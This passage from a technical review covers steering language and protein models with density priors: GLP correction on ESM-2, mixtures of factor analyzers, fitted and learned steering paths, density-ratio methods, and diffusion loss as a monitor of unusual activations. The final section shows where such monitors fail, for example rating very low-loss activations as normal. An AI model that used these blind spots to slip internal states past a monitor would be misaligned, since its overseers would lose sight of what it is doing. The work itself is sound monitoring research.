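ESM-2 is a masked language model, which predicts hidden residues from the visible ones on both sides. It does not write a protein from left to right, so Hinjos and Urcelay start from an existing protein and rewrite it in 30 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Hide a random 10% of the residues, run the host, and take the activations at the hidden positions after the fourth of its six layers.
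2. Add the steering direction at the chosen strength, then rescale each activation to its original length.
3. In the corrected runs only, add noise up to $t = 0.7$ and let GLP remove it in 20 steps.
4. Run the remaining layers on the result and draw a new amino acid for each hidden position from the host's predictions.

Each round rewrites a given residue with probability 0.1, so 30 rounds rewrite about $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%, of the protein at least once.

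Hinjos and Urcelay rank a sample of proteins by the property and use the difference between the average activations of the top and bottom quarters as the steering direction. For each property, they steer 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down. They use seven strengths from 0 to 0.642, where 1 would add a vector as long as a typical activation. They steer each protein at each strength with and without the correction, which gives 1,120 generated proteins per property.

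The edit rescales each activation to its original length, so it only rotates the activation, typically by about 14 degrees at a strength of 0.257 and 33 degrees at 0.642. The uncorrected runs therefore already include rescaling, which Luo and colleagues did not test.

### Larger changes from smaller edits

Hinjos and Urcelay measure success by subtracting the effect of steering down from the effect of steering up, so a side effect that shifts both groups equally cancels out. The table gives this difference in units of the property's standard deviation among natural proteins.

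| Strength | Hydrophobicity, plain | Hydrophobicity, corrected | Charge, plain | Charge, corrected | Instability, plain | Instability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.257 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.642 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

At a strength of 0.257, corrected steering separates the two groups by 1.58 points of hydrophobicity, compared with 0.08 for plain steering. Plain steering clearly affects all three properties only at strengths of 0.385 and above. Corrected steering at 0.257 has a slightly larger effect on hydrophobicity than plain steering at 0.642. For charge, the advantage of corrected steering shrinks to a factor of 1.3 at the highest strength.

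The correction strengthens the edit, which is surprising because, under the Gaussian formula in the previous section, a correction with this much noise would keep only 39% of a shift along a component of average variance. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that the property responds more because the correction makes the activation typical again.

They support this with a test that involves no rewriting. Steering real activations towards hydrophobicity at the highest strength raises GLP's loss from 0.869 to 1.743, and one correction pass lowers it to 0.944, removing 91% of the increase. However, the same network makes the correction and scores it, so the test shows only that GLP can produce activations that are typical by its own measure. An independent test would need a different density model or the host's response.

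The hidden positions could be another reason for the stronger effect. Hinjos and Urcelay trained GLP on activations from complete proteins, but the loop corrects activations at positions where the residue is hidden from the host. GLP may turn an activation compatible with several amino acids into one that resembles a particular amino acid, and a small push could then determine which one. In that case, GLP would partly determine the residues, instead of leaving that entirely to the host. Repeating the experiment with a GLP trained on activations from partly hidden proteins would test this.

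### The correction changes proteins without any steering

At strength zero, steps 1, 3 and 4 still run, which shows what the procedure does by itself. Without the correction, proteins that start with low hydrophobicity gain 0.35 points and those that start high lose 0.28. Both groups move towards the middle, as expected when a model replaces unusual residues with more likely ones.

With the correction, the first group gains 1.15 points and the second gains 0.54. The correction adds an average of 0.81 points over the uncorrected loop, or 1.77 standard deviations. The proteins gain leucine and valine, which repel water, and lose residues of all four main charged amino acids. Their net charge hardly changes because they lose similar numbers of positive and negative residues.

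This drift is about as large as the steering effect at moderate strength. At a strength of 0.257, the groups steered up and down differ by 3.5 standard deviations, so each moves by about 1.7 on average. A researcher who used corrected steering at this strength to make a protein less hydrophobic could end up with one about as hydrophobic as the uncorrected loop would have produced without steering.

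Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that moving activations towards high density itself shifts a protein's composition towards whatever GLP treats as typical. But a pull towards the average natural protein can't explain the result, because the hydrophobic proteins were already more hydrophobic than average and became even more so. A perfect model wouldn't cause this drift in natural activations either, because adding noise and then removing it would change individual activations but not their overall distribution. The drift therefore points to errors in GLP or a mismatch between its training data and the activations in the loop. The hidden positions are an obvious possible source of that mismatch.

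### Naturalness does not survive decoding

Hinjos and Urcelay also feed the finished proteins back into ESM-2 and measure GLP's loss on the resulting activations. Proteins from the corrected runs are no more typical by this measure than those from the plain runs.

This is because the host never passes the corrected activation on to the next round. At each hidden position, it uses the activation to choose one of 20 amino acids, and in the next round it recomputes all the activations from the sequence. The correction can therefore affect the finished protein only through those choices, and anything else it restored in the activation's 320 numbers is lost.

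A high loss on an edited activation may come from the edit, but a finished protein's activations have not been edited, so a high loss there means that the protein itself is unusual. GLP cannot prevent unusual proteins because it corrects each residue separately. For example, a chain made almost entirely of hydrophobic residues is unusual, even though a single hydrophobic residue is ordinary in a natural protein.

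### Folding and the amount of rewriting

The six sets of starting proteins have average pTM scores between 0.37 and 0.65. After 30 rounds with no steering and no correction, all six averages are between 0.23 and 0.32. The scores fall most for the proteins that folded best, and the stable set's average drops from 0.65 to 0.29. Neither the correction nor stronger steering changes these scores much.

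Hinjos and Urcelay therefore attribute the drop in predicted folding to the rewriting. They varied the share of residues hidden per round and the number of rounds, and found that only the total share of the protein rewritten mattered. Predicted folding stayed close to that of the starting proteins until the loop had rewritten about 15% of the residues, which takes fewer than two rounds at 10% each. After that, predicted folding declined while the steering effect kept growing. They ran this comparison at a lower sampling temperature than the main experiment, so the host sampled likely residues more often, and the safe share may be smaller at the main experiment's temperature.

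They also tried two other ways of choosing residues. One hid only the residues to which the host assigned the lowest probability and froze the rest. It did much worse than the standard loop, with 92.7% of its outputs dominated by one or a few amino acids or containing long repeats, compared with 8.5%.

The other was beam search, from McCarter, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *How to make the most of your masked language model*. The standard loop resamples each residue from local predictions and cannot reject a sequence that makes little sense as a whole. Beam search scores whole sequences and keeps several of the best after each substitution. When McCarter and colleagues made antibodies in the laboratory, beam search had a higher success rate than this kind of resampling with all three models on which they tested both.

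Hinjos and Urcelay scored the candidates using the steered and corrected activations and limited the number of substitutions. The folding scores below come from separate runs without steering or correction. The steering effects are for the highest steering strength.

| Method | Average pTM without steering | Steering effect on hydrophobicity |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 substitutions | 0.486 | 0.07 |
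| Beam search, 25 substitutions | 0.438 | 0.27 |
| Beam search, 50 substitutions | 0.409 | 0.51 |
| Standard loop, 30 rounds | 0.293 | 3.99 |

The starting proteins average about 0.50, so five substitutions do almost no harm but also achieve almost nothing. Allowing more substitutions helps, whereas making the steering twenty times stronger barely helps. When Hinjos and Urcelay extrapolate the beam-search trend to the amount of rewriting in the standard loop, it ends up near the loop's results. They conclude that both methods face the same trade-off, although beam search may do less damage per substitution. They did not run the two methods at the same number of changes, so it remains uncertain how much the search method contributes.

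Other results suggest that extensive rewriting is not always so harmful. Zhang and colleagues used ESM-2-650M, a host about 80 times larger, and redrew every residue once while excluding the least likely amino acids. They measured folding with pLDDT, ESMFold's average confidence in the local structure. Without steering, it was between 0.58 and 0.71, depending on the starting proteins. These numbers are not directly comparable with pTM, which is a different score, but much of the damage in the smaller model could come from using a weak host and redrawing each residue three times on average.

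Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger steering harms folding. In one set of proteins, pLDDT fell from 0.66 to 0.32 as they increased the strength. Hinjos and Urcelay may have missed such an effect because their loop had already brought pTM so low that further damage would be hard to see. For the same reason, their experiment is a weak test of whether the correction protects folding. Repeating it on the larger host with less rewriting would be more informative.

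A simpler repair, limiting the size of the edit at every layer, sometimes worked. With this limit, Zhang and colleagues' steering raised the predicted melting temperature from 55.3 to 64.1 °C and left pLDDT at 0.71. They found no repair that raised solubility by a comparable amount without harming the structure.

### Structural targets

Hydrophobicity, charge and instability depend on single residues or neighbouring pairs. Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to produce four structures that depend on how residues are arranged. They used SAE features from *InterPLM* (2024), which trained SAEs on each layer of ESM-2-8M. For each structure, they took the feature that best detected it in natural proteins and set that feature to a chosen value.

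The proteins in this experiment were 25 to 40 residues long. The loop made 100 separate attempts, hiding and redrawing every residue at once in each, and kept the version with the highest feature value.

Only helices improved consistently. The correction alone raised the share of residues in a helix from 54% to 77%. Forcing the feature alone raised it to 72–76%, and doing both raised it to 75–80%. The correction alone therefore produced most of the gain seen with both. This gain may be another case of drift, because the correction added leucine in the earlier experiment, and leucine favours helices.

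Beta strands, the extended stretches that pair up to form sheets, remained rare. At the highest setting, they made up 11% of residues without the correction and 6% with it. Coiled coils are helices wound around each other. The share of proteins in which the detection program found them rose from 6% to 33%, but on inspection these were long single helices. No protein contained a complete zinc finger, though the correction raised a graded score of resemblance to zinc fingers, mainly by adding histidine, one of the amino acids that hold the zinc ion.

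Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the pattern to the distance between the amino acids that each structure depends on. A helix depends mostly on which amino acids occur within a short stretch, so steering each position can make one more likely. A sheet needs two strands to line up, a coiled coil needs two helices with matching patterns, and a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines in the right places. Steering each position separately changes which amino acids appear but does not coordinate distant ones.

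The decoding method also makes coordination harder. Every residue is hidden, so the host model draws all the amino acids at once and cannot adjust one choice to another. If it kept a well-placed cysteine and redrew the rest, it might complete the pattern. The experiment therefore does not rule out producing such structures by steering single residues.

The zinc-finger feature was the best detector of the four, with an F1 of 0.907, but forcing it never produced the structure. A unit that identifies a concept well may still be a poor way to control it. This is a reason not to treat meta-neurons' probing scores as evidence that they would be useful for steering.

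Predicted folding was poor, with average pTM never above 0.39. Some pLDDT scores looked better, reaching 73 out of 100, but ESMFold tends to score short chains too high. In *Folding the unfoldable 2*, sequences that are probably not real proteins had an average pLDDT of 39.8 overall and 56.3 when they had at most 50 residues.

### Which lessons apply to text models

A control at zero strength is needed for any host. In Llama 8B, the correction slightly worsens predictions even on unedited activations, but Luo and colleagues do not report whether it also moves the text towards a particular topic, tone or sentiment. A consistent drift towards positive sentiment could be mistaken for successful steering, though it can't explain all of their results, because the correction improved steering towards both positive and negative sentiment. Their tests of SAE features and personas did not include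 steering in an opposite direction, so a comparison with text that was corrected but not steered would be useful there.

Text models also turn activations into discrete outputs, so a natural activation does not guarantee natural text. Researchers could feed steered text back into Llama without editing its activations, then compare those activations with the ones ordinary text produces. The result might differ from the one for proteins because, as Llama writes, it keeps information from its later layers about earlier tokens. Corrected activations can therefore keep influencing the text, whereas the protein loop recomputes everything in each round.

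The damage from repeated rewriting should not carry over directly to Llama, which generates each token once and can use all the earlier tokens. It can therefore keep distant parts of a text consistent even though GLP corrects each token's activation separately. Llama's input also has no masked positions, so apart from the effect of steering, GLP corrects the same kind of activation it was trained on.

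Masked diffusion language models are a closer match, because they start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds. *ILRR* (2026) steers such a model towards the content of a reference text. In each round, it hides part of the reference to match the current state of the generated text, so that their activations are comparable. A GLP for these models would probably need to be trained on activations from texts at every stage of completion.

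## Mixtures of Gaussians, fitted manifolds and density ratios as alternatives

GLP improves strong steering, but a simpler model of where activations lie might also do this. Researchers have tried several that assume less than PCA or an SAE but more than a diffusion model. Like GLP, a mixture of many Gaussians is a prior over all of a layer's activations. Fitted curves and density ratios each cover only one concept or behaviour at a time.

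### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A single Gaussian peaks at the empty centre of the weekday circle, but a mixture of seven small Gaussians, one for each day, does not. If each had a standard deviation of 0.1, the density halfway between Monday and Thursday would be about a hundred trillion times lower than at a real weekday. A check based on the mixture would therefore flag the half-finished edit that looked typical under the single Gaussian.

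Thousands of Gaussians with full covariance matrices would have far too many numbers to fit. Shafran and colleagues use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), in which each Gaussian, or region, has only a few directions of its own. The model generates an activation by picking region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and computing

$$a = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions (ten per region in their large models), and $z$ holds one standard Gaussian draw for each direction. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a separate variance for each entry of the activation, but these variances are the same in every region. The density is then

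$$p(a) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(a \mid \mu_k,\; W_kW_k^\top + \Psi\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance, and $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

Training starts with centres chosen by k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters to maximise the likelihood, which means minimising the average of $-\log p(a)$. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations per model.

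To read an activation, one uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that each region produced it:

$$R_k(a) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(a\mid\mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(a\mid\mu_i, C_i)}, \qquad C_k = W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$$

The activation is then approximately the most probable region's centre plus an offset $W_k\hat z$, where $\hat z$ is the best estimate of its position along the region's directions. One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards that region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. One of the region's directions promotes fantasy words, another promotes television words, and a third promotes words from detective and spy stories. Rotating the directions within a region leaves the density unchanged, so Shafran and colleagues treat the whole offset as the meaningful unit and use single directions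 only as illustrations.

Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others cover a broad theme. Large themes such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions assessed with a language model, 61% were judged to share a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

A mixture handles combinations of concepts less easily than a dictionary does. For a token in an Arabic article about the Golden Gate Bridge, an SAE can add a feature for Arabic to one for the bridge. An MFA needs either a region for that combination or a region for one concept with a local direction for the other, so the number of regions could grow quickly. Shafran and colleagues also warn that an MFA may assign an activation unlike the training data to the nearest region even if it fits badly there.

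### How interpretable the parts are

Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts. An MFA gives a centre and an offset, while an SAE gives one part per active feature. They then calculated the share of the parts' total length that came from parts a judge found interpretable. This share averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

The judges used different criteria, however. For an SAE feature, a language model decided whether its existing Neuronpedia description was related to the text. For an MFA offset, graduate students compared the activation with the ten whose positions in the region were most similar and the ten whose positions were least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with the similar ones that was weak or absent in the others. This test needs no existing description, and it judges ten directions together instead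 of one at a time. A fairer comparison would also test whether activations with similar SAE features share a concept. The MFA is simpler to read, with two parts instead of dozens, but the difference in scoring could explain much of the gap.

A more readable description of an activation can leave out more of it. Shafran and colleagues' figures show sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructing activations more accurately than mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) in 8 of 12 comparisons, although their text says SAEs do so in every setting. At layer 8 of Llama, the MFAs' squared error was about a fifth of the SAE's.

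### Locating what the host uses

They also tested whether the parts of an MFA correspond to variables that the host model uses. The test comes from MIB, a benchmark in which researchers swap part of an activation between two inputs and check whether the answer changes as it should. In its RAVEL tasks, the variable is a city's continent, country or language. In its multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the right answer in the list.

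For PCA, SAEs and MFAs, a training procedure uses labelled examples to choose which components, features or regions to swap. The "masking" column shows results for the same procedure without a learned set of directions. DAS, which learns the directions, is the strongest supervised method. The scores are percentages.

| Host | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
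| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

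The MFA beats the SAE on every task and comes close to DAS on facts about cities, but is far behind DAS on answer position. Part of its lead over the SAEs may come from the training data. Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs of 25 to 250 regions for this benchmark, using its own prompts, while the SAEs were large models trained on general text.

They then repeated the test on Gemma using only the centres. The scores for cities hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The region alone is apparently enough to tell which continent a city is on, while the position of an answer seems to show up only as variation within a region.

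A further control makes it less clear that dividing the space into regions helps. A single factor analyzer with as many directions as one region of the MFA matched the MFA on the city tasks. On answer position it scored only about 35 on both hosts, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that local regions matter. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 and 74.3, so the single factor analyzer may have had too few directions.

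### Steering towards a region

To steer with an MFA, one moves the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.4, 60% of the original activation remains. At 1, every activation would become the centre, and all information about the context would be lost. In a test on Gemma, adding the centre as an ordinary steering direction scored 0.12 on average, compared with 0.24 for interpolating towards it. This makes sense if a centre is a point in activation space rather than a direction.

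Shafran and colleagues steered continuations of "I think that" towards 250 randomly chosen MFA centres or SAE features at each layer. They tried 15 strengths for each and kept the best result, measured by the harmonic mean of a concept score and a fluency score, each from 0 to 2. The MFAs' median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 did better than any unsupervised method. MFAs with more regions did not steer consistently better.

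The improvement came from the concept score. Fluency was slightly lower than with SAEs. In the later layers, for example, it was 0.86 to 0.95 for the largest and smallest MFAs and 0.96 to 1.00 for the SAEs. This is not very surprising, because the steering rule ignores the MFA's density and moves the activation in a straight line towards a centre, whatever lies between them. These results therefore do not show whether an MFA could repair an edit the way GLP does.

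### Steering along a fitted curve

If researchers already know how a concept's values are ordered, they can fit the path itself. Wurgaft and colleagues do this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". Their procedure, called manifold steering, has four steps:

1. Record the activation at layer 28 for many questions, and reduce it to 64 dimensions with PCA.
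2. Average the activations that share an answer, which gives one point for Monday, one for Tuesday, and so on.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through these averages in the known order. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months.
4. To steer from one value to another, move the activation along the curve.

They judge each path by the host's outputs. At every step, they record the probabilities of the seven weekdays plus an eighth entry for all other words. They also fit a curve through the output probabilities that the host gives without steering. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

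$$d(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is 0 when they are identical. If one set is split evenly between Monday and Tuesday and the other between Monday and Thursday, the distance is 0.69. The score for a path, which they call its energy, adds up the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on the unsteered curve. Lower is more natural.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
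|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve lowers the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the host's outputs follow the natural curve, without using the fitted activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This is good evidence that the shape affects the host's outputs and is not only a pattern in its inputs.

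The same approach worked on a two-dimensional example, where the host learned a 5-by-5 grid of words from its prompt. Moving along one axis of a fitted surface changed the predicted word's row or column and left the other nearly constant. In a small video model of a car in a valley, moving along the curve took the car smoothly uphill, while moving along a straight line produced blurred images.

However, the straight path and the curve end at the same average activation. Someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday could take the straight path, so the curve helps mainly with intermediate settings. Fitting the curve also requires labelled examples and a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only next-token predictions, and they leave open whether traits such as sycophancy have a shape that one could fit this way.

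### Learning the path from the host's outputs

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove the need for labels and a known order. They train an autoencoder whose encoder turns an activation into a short code, with as many numbers as the concept has values. They train it to make the distance between two codes match the difference between the host's output probabilities for the two activations. Researchers have to list the words that count as answers, but they don't have to give the right answer to each question.

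The encoder supplies a new measure of distance, under which a step is long if it changes the host's outputs a lot. To steer, an optimiser places a series of points between two activations and adjusts them to minimise the path's length by this measure. For the weekdays task, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the measure directly from the host's last layers. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, but each took about three minutes to find instead of 30 seconds.

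They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on Wurgaft and colleagues' four tasks. The table gives the energy of each path, and these values are comparable with each other but not with those in the previous table.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
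| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path is much more natural on weekdays and months, and less natural on letters and ages. It also moves the host more reliably to the target. The final probability of the target was 0.20 for weekdays, compared with 0.05 for both other methods, and 0.79 for ages, compared with 0.14.

The fitted curve barely differs from a straight line in these runs, which conflicts with Wurgaft and colleagues' results. Neither had much effect on weekdays, where the host's most likely next word was a weekday at only 4% to 5% of the points along the path. A method that has little effect on the host can also get a low energy, because the host's outputs stay close to where they started. Oozeer and colleagues suggest this is why the simpler methods look more natural on letters and ages.

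They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the straight line and the fitted curve change only a 64-dimensional part of it. When they trained encoders on the 64-dimensional version, none of the 22 they tested steered the host any better than a straight line. Replacing the whole activation may therefore explain much of the improvement. The obvious control is a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, which they leave to future work. Until someone runs it, it is hard to tell from these results whether the learned shape of the path matters.

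### Following a density ratio

Many steering methods start from two sets of examples, one with a wanted quality, such as truthfulness, and one without it. Let $p_+$ be the density of activations in the wanted set and $p_-$ the density in the unwanted set. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, describe steering as moving an activation in the direction that most rapidly increases

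$$\log p_+(a) - \log p_-(a)$$

Plain mean-difference steering turns out to be a special case. Suppose both densities are Gaussians with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then

$$\log p_\pm(a) = -\frac{\lVert a-\mu_\pm\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \nabla\log p_\pm(a) = \frac{\mu_\pm - a}{\sigma^2}$$

and subtracting the two gradients gives

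$$\frac{(\mu_+ - a) - (\mu_- - a)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sigma^2}$$

The activation $a$ cancels out, so the direction is the same everywhere: the difference between the two averages.

The derivation also shows how such steering can go wrong. Suppose activations are single numbers, and the wanted and unwanted ones follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 1 and −1. The wanted density is about 7 times the unwanted one at 1 and about 485 million times at 10, so steering to increase the ratio keeps pushing the activation further. But at 10 the wanted density is only about three billionths of a billionth of its peak, and the host practically never produces such an activation. The density ratio doesn't show this because it only compares how well the two distributions fit, even where both fit badly, whereas a prior such as GLP measures whether the activation is plausible at all.

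Other assumptions about the densities give other steering methods. If the two Gaussians share a covariance $\Sigma$ that is not spherical, the direction becomes $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, which gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets also estimates the log ratio, and its weights give a fixed direction. ODESteer, by Hongjue Zhao and colleagues, estimates the log ratio with a polynomial instead. The steering direction then changes as the activation moves, so ODESteer takes several small steps.

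Dalili and colleagues' method, COBRAS, estimates the direction from individual examples. It moves the activation towards nearby wanted examples and away from nearby unwanted ones, with weights that come partly from matching the two sets to each other. It follows the plain density ratio exactly only in a limiting case. COBRAS rotates the activation without changing its length, and it weakens the edit when a prompt's activation is far from the examples in both sets.

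The table shows the main scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Helpfulness is the percentage of answers preferred to the unsteered model's, the truthfulness score combines truthfulness and informativeness, and lower toxicity is better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 43.0 | 0.218 |
| Mean difference | 50.9 | 61.0 | 0.152 |
| ODESteer | 56.3 | 62.5 | 0.124 |
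| COBRAS | 59.7 | 68.1 | 0.107 |

COBRAS had the best average on 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Some margins were small, such as 69.7 against ODESteer's 69.2 for truthfulness on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama, truthfulness rose but the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. COBRAS slows text generation by 32%. A reduced version slows it by 7% but scores 1.8 points lower on truthfulness.

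Weakening the edit on unfamiliar prompts also helps with other methods. Dalili and colleagues applied a simple rule, based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples, to four steering methods fitted to truthfulness. With the rule, accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to the unsteered model's for all four, but truthfulness scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A user who mainly wants to avoid side effects might therefore need only a rough idea of where the training examples lie.

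### Comparison with GLP

| Method | What it is trained on | What a user can read | Probability density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Unlabelled activations | Regions with typical texts, and positions within them | Exact for the fitted model |
| Fitted curve | Activations labelled with ordered values | Position along one concept | None |
| COBRAS | Wanted and unwanted examples | Closeness to each set of examples | Rough estimates near the examples |
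| GLP | Unlabelled activations | Meta-neurons, which still need interpreting | Only through a slow calculation |

The MFA is the closest alternative to GLP because it models all the activations at a layer without labels. Its likelihood is exact only for the fitted mixture, which may describe real activations poorly. GLP can in principle learn shapes that a mixture would need a great many regions to cover.

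An MFA also takes less computation to use than GLP. For Llama 8B, an MFA with 32,000 regions has about 1.4 billion numbers in its centres and directions, compared with GLP's 3.4 billion weights. Calculating a density uses each of those numbers about once, and steering towards a known centre takes almost no computation. Luo and colleagues run GLP about 20 times to correct one activation, which takes roughly 50 times as much arithmetic as calculating an MFA density.

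No published study seems to compare GLP directly with any of these methods. Luo et al. and Shafran et al. both improve on SAE steering in Llama 8B, but they use different layers, prompts and ways of combining the scores, so their results don't show which of the two methods is better.

An MFA can also remove noise, so it would be fairly easy to test directly against GLP. For a single Gaussian region, the best estimate of the clean activation is a linear function of the noisy one. For a mixture, the best estimate is the average of the regions' estimates, weighted by the probability that each region produced the noisy activation. Researchers could therefore replace GLP with an MFA in the noise-and-denoise correction, keep the layer and noise the same, and compare the resulting text. If the MFA repaired edits equally well, they would get the benefit of a prior along with regions they can name.

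## Evidence on density as a measure of how unusual an activation is

A prior could also help people notice unusual internal states that nobody has edited. Luo and colleagues took the idea of using diffusion loss for this from work on image models, where researchers already use the loss to measure how typical an image is. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this on a language model. Hinjos and Urcelay found that steering raises GLP's loss on protein activations, but a monitor would also have to detect other kinds of unusual activations. Work on images, language models and proteins suggests that an unusually low loss can be as suspicious as a high one.

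### High density and typicality

It seems natural that unusual things should have low probability density, but in many dimensions this can be badly wrong. Suppose activations followed a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 8B's activations. The log density of an activation $a$ would be

$$\log p(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2 - \tfrac{4096}{2}\log 2\pi$$

which is highest at the origin. Each entry of a sample has an average square of 1, so the squared length is close to 4,096 and the length close to 64, give or take about 0.7. The origin's log density is therefore 4,096/2 = 2,048 nats higher than a typical sample's (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so the origin is $e^{2048}$ times as dense). Yet the chance of drawing a sample with a length below 32 is less than one in $10^{565}$.

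This happens because the probability of landing in a region depends on both its density and its volume, and there is vastly more volume at a distance of 64 than near the centre. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur, because nearly all the probability belongs to the enormous number of sequences with about 600 heads. Statisticians call the region that contains nearly all samples the typical set.

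The diffusion loss has the same blind spot. To score one activation, a researcher would average GLP's training loss on it over several noise levels. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) uses a score of this kind to screen computer chips for defects. It needs only one pass through the network per noise level, much less than generating a sample. For the standard Gaussian, the ideal denoiser's loss per entry, averaged over all noise levels, works out as

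$$\frac{\pi}{4}\left(1+\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{4096}\right)$$

The loss is 1.57 for an activation of typical length, 3.93 for one twice as long, and 0.79 at the origin. A monitor that flagged only high losses would catch an activation lengthened by strong steering, but would rate the origin as more normal than any real activation.

The diffusion loss is also not equivalent to the density. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out that flow matching trains a network to predict an average velocity, which does not guarantee a calibrated density at any particular point. For a Gaussian with unequal variances, the log density penalises a shift of a given size along a component with variance $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/\lambda$, while the ideal diffusion loss penalises it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, a shift along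 it counts 100 times as much in the log density but only 10 times as much in the loss. The loss is therefore less sensitive than the log density to edits along directions in which activations hardly vary.

### Image models that preferred foreign pictures

Researchers found this problem in image models years before anyone modelled the activations of language models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured its density on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and SVHN images averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the flow's average log-density was about 2,300 nats higher on SVHN, although its training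 data contained no house numbers.

Two other types of generative model, and an average over five flows, gave the same result. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, meaning that both sets have roughly the same average pixel values but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, a foreign set with the same mean and 20% less variance would have an average log density about 410 nats higher than the real data. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their density. Their derivation covers only a restricted type of flow,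 but the problem also appeared in less restricted flows.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to what the network learns most easily. Their flows predict some pixels from others, most easily by copying neighbouring pixels, which works as well on house numbers as on dogs. They also prove that for any bounded density model and any finite set of foreign images, another model exists with the same density on the training images and an arbitrarily high density on the foreign ones. High density on the training images therefore does not guarantee low density on foreign ones. When they restricted the part of the flow that copies neighbours, a flow trained on pictures of clothing no longer assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, but one trained on faces still assigned slightly higher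 density to house numbers than to faces.

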